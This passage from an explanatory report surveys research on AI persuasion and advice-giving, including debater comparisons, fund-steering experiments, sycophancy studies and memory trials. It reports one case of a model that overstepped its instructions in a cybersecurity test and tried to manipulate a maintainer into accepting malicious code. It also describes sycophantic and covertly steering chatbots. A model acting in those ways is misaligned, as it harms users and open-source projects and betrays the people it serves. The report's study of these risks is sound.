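The trial measured how readily people take advice on problems they have raised themselves. Its high rate of advice-following is therefore not evidence that chatbots can persuade people to adopt views they did not hold, and perhaps opposed. Someone who asks how to sleep better and then gives up evening coffee has not necessarily changed her mind about anything, and she might still resist a chatbot that tried to change her vote.

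Other experiments at the institute do provide such evidence. AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues in three experiments with over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that conversations in this research moved people's attitudes by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the person made little difference. AISI concludes in its December 2026 overview that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

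*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted attitudes by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

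The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed (95% interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better than the coached debaters). Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a short conversation. Consumer chatbots don't have these limits, so the result without them is closer to everyday use.

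In another of their experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, but in Cheung's experiment, AI advice left donations unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI in the fundraising experiment was tasked with raising money rather than helping someone think about how much to give.

### Does persuasion carry over to the world?

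Researchers pay participants in these experiments to read and reply. Simon argues that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention, even for a chatbot that argues well. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Those figures include the cost of reaching people, which may be why the saving is modest even though a chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

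Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to persuasive AI, yet finds no evidence that it works outside experiments. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, but warns that AI's current persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure.

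This argument is stronger for political campaigns than for personal advice. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job has already given it her attention, described her situation and invited a recommendation. Influence in private conversations would also leave little public trace, so the lack of visible cases is less reassuring. It remains uncertain whether anything would lead the chatbot to push her in a particular direction.

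### When advice is bad or has a hidden purpose

People's readiness to follow a chatbot's advice does little harm when the advice is sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the advice is wrong or serves someone else's interests. The UK trial could not test this danger because the researchers filtered out harmful replies and gave the chatbot no aim of its own.

In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, one provider charged less for each purchase and the other less for management, so the better choice depended on how much a person invested and was hard for most people to see at a glance. A random draw decided which provider a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini would promote. The chatbot steered many people towards the fund it promoted, and its effect was larger than that of human advisers working for a commission, by 9.9 percentage points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points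 when promoting the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 participants chose between fictional funds. Most people know far less about fund fees than about their own marriage, so the effect on personal decisions could be smaller. Disclosing a bank's financial interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling them. Regulation that relies on disclosure alone therefore looks like weak protection.

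Expertise may not be much protection either. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Without the specialists' knowledge, the agent was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options at each of several decisions. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But a company could use the same kind of influence to favour its own products, and its users might believe they had decided for themselves.

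A model can also pursue a harmful purpose that no person chose. AISI reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its instructions to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. This is a single case and far from personal advice, but the model tried to influence someone for a goal that person did not share.

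Sycophancy is a more ordinary cause of bad advice. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* study that Myra Cheng led with other co-authors. In that study, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic LLM became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. It is hard for users to correct this because agreement feels helpful. In the UK trial, people were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot flattered them, although this was only a correlation. Cheng and colleagues also mention a large analysis of real conversations, in which users sometimes gave higher ratings when the chatbot made decisions for them, such as by writing an emotionally important message word for word. Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

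### Does repeated use deepen the influence?

*Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice published in September 2026, is the most direct test of memory and personalisation. Participants talked for 15 to 20 minutes each day with a randomly assigned chatbot that had no personal information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a long questionnaire.

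People in all three groups became slightly more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions over time, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the group without personalisation, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations, which is the opposite of personalisation's effect in the UK trial. The gap then narrowed, most clearly for the questionnaire group.

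The researchers suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know people too soon. But in the first session, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It differed from the unpersonalised chatbot only in its instructions on how to tailor its replies. That group's first-day difference must therefore come from those instructions or from chance, and they may also explain much of the questionnaire group's result.

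After the last conversation, participants took a test of over-reliance. The AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the unpersonalised group. The memory group accepted somewhat more plausible ones, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. Memory may have made people more receptive without making them less critical, though this task is a poor proxy for a decision about a partner. Participants took the test only once, so it cannot show whether five days of use had made them more reliant.

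People with the memory chatbot or the unpersonalised one became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group did not. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of these people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the changes over time may have come from taking part in a study about AI advice.

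So far, these results give more reason to monitor repeated use than to focus on memory in particular. However, a chatbot that remembers people may bring them back more often in ordinary life, and the trial could not detect this because the researchers decided how often participants talked to the chatbot. The amount of personal information participants revealed also grew slightly faster among those with the memory chatbot, which would give a commercial chatbot more information to use.

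### Asking a chatbot what to do

Cheng and colleagues call it "oracle" use when someone asks an LLM for a judgement, as in "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", instead of asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair. The share of oracle requests rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026 in nearly 141,000 messages donated by their 52 volunteers. The volunteers regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so they are not typical users.

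To find out whether people treat AI differently from a person, the researchers had another 520 people discuss a decision they were facing. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while the rest were told that the LLM was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the disclosed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Beliefs about AI probably explain part of this difference, but an LLM pretending to be human also writes differently, which could have changed what people asked.

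Developers can also influence how much people hand over to a chatbot by changing how it behaves. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and found that oracle requests made up 4.4% of messages to the neutral chatbot, 5.4% to the affirming one and 5.5% to the challenging one. The share grew over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot. These differences are small, but they can be attributed to the chatbots because people were randomly assigned to them.

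Developers may not want to reduce AI's influence over life decisions. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, the models gave fewer ready-made judgements. In a separate test with further-trained models, 200 people preferred direct answers to less directive ones, but chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them form their own interpretation. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to offer the direct answers people initially prefer.

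### What wellbeing scores may miss

People may have good reasons to like direct answers, and the lack of a measurable gain in wellbeing does not make the advice worthless. A chatbot is cheap and available at any hour. It can save someone an hour of searching or help them write an email they have put off for weeks, and neither would noticeably change a score based on questions about mood, sleep and social life. One of Cheng's volunteers felt overwhelmed by decisions and wanted something else to handle them. After seeing their own records, 25 of the 52 volunteers said they used AI about the right amount, while 23 said they used it more than they wanted.

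Privacy is another attraction of AI advice. MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which people rated human advisers as more competent than AI. But anyone who admits an embarrassing mistake to a knowledgeable person risks being judged, so people may hold back information a good adviser needs. Someone hiding a debt from her family might get better help from a less competent adviser if she tells that adviser everything.

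AI advice should also be compared with what people would otherwise do, which is often not to see a professional. De Silva and colleagues collected prompts for financial advice from 1,000 people and used them to simulate the results of following an LLM's answers. According to Stanford's business school, the advice was imperfect but better than how many people make decisions, such as by asking friends and family or doing a simple internet search. The UK trial did not make this comparison for health, careers or relationships, but harmful replies were rare by its measure.

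### A rough estimate of scale

Even a rare problem can affect many people when so many use chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of LLM users regularly ask for personal advice, which would be up to 240 million of OpenAI's users. In the 2025 version, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply without the filter. At that rate, about 2.4 million out of 240 million people would receive one.

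This estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude. The 20% is an upper figure, and halving it would halve the result. The 1% comes from single 20-minute conversations with an older model, mostly about minor problems, and includes only the harmful replies that the filter caught. Newer models and companies' own safeguards could lower the true rate, while users in crisis could raise it.

Repeated use matters even more. If each conversation carried an independent 1% risk of a potentially harmful reply, a person who had 50 conversations in a year would have about a 40% chance of receiving at least one, and the total would rise to about 95 million people. This total is probably too high, because such replies are likely to cluster among certain people and subjects. It is also impossible to calculate from the trial how many people would act on a harmful reply.
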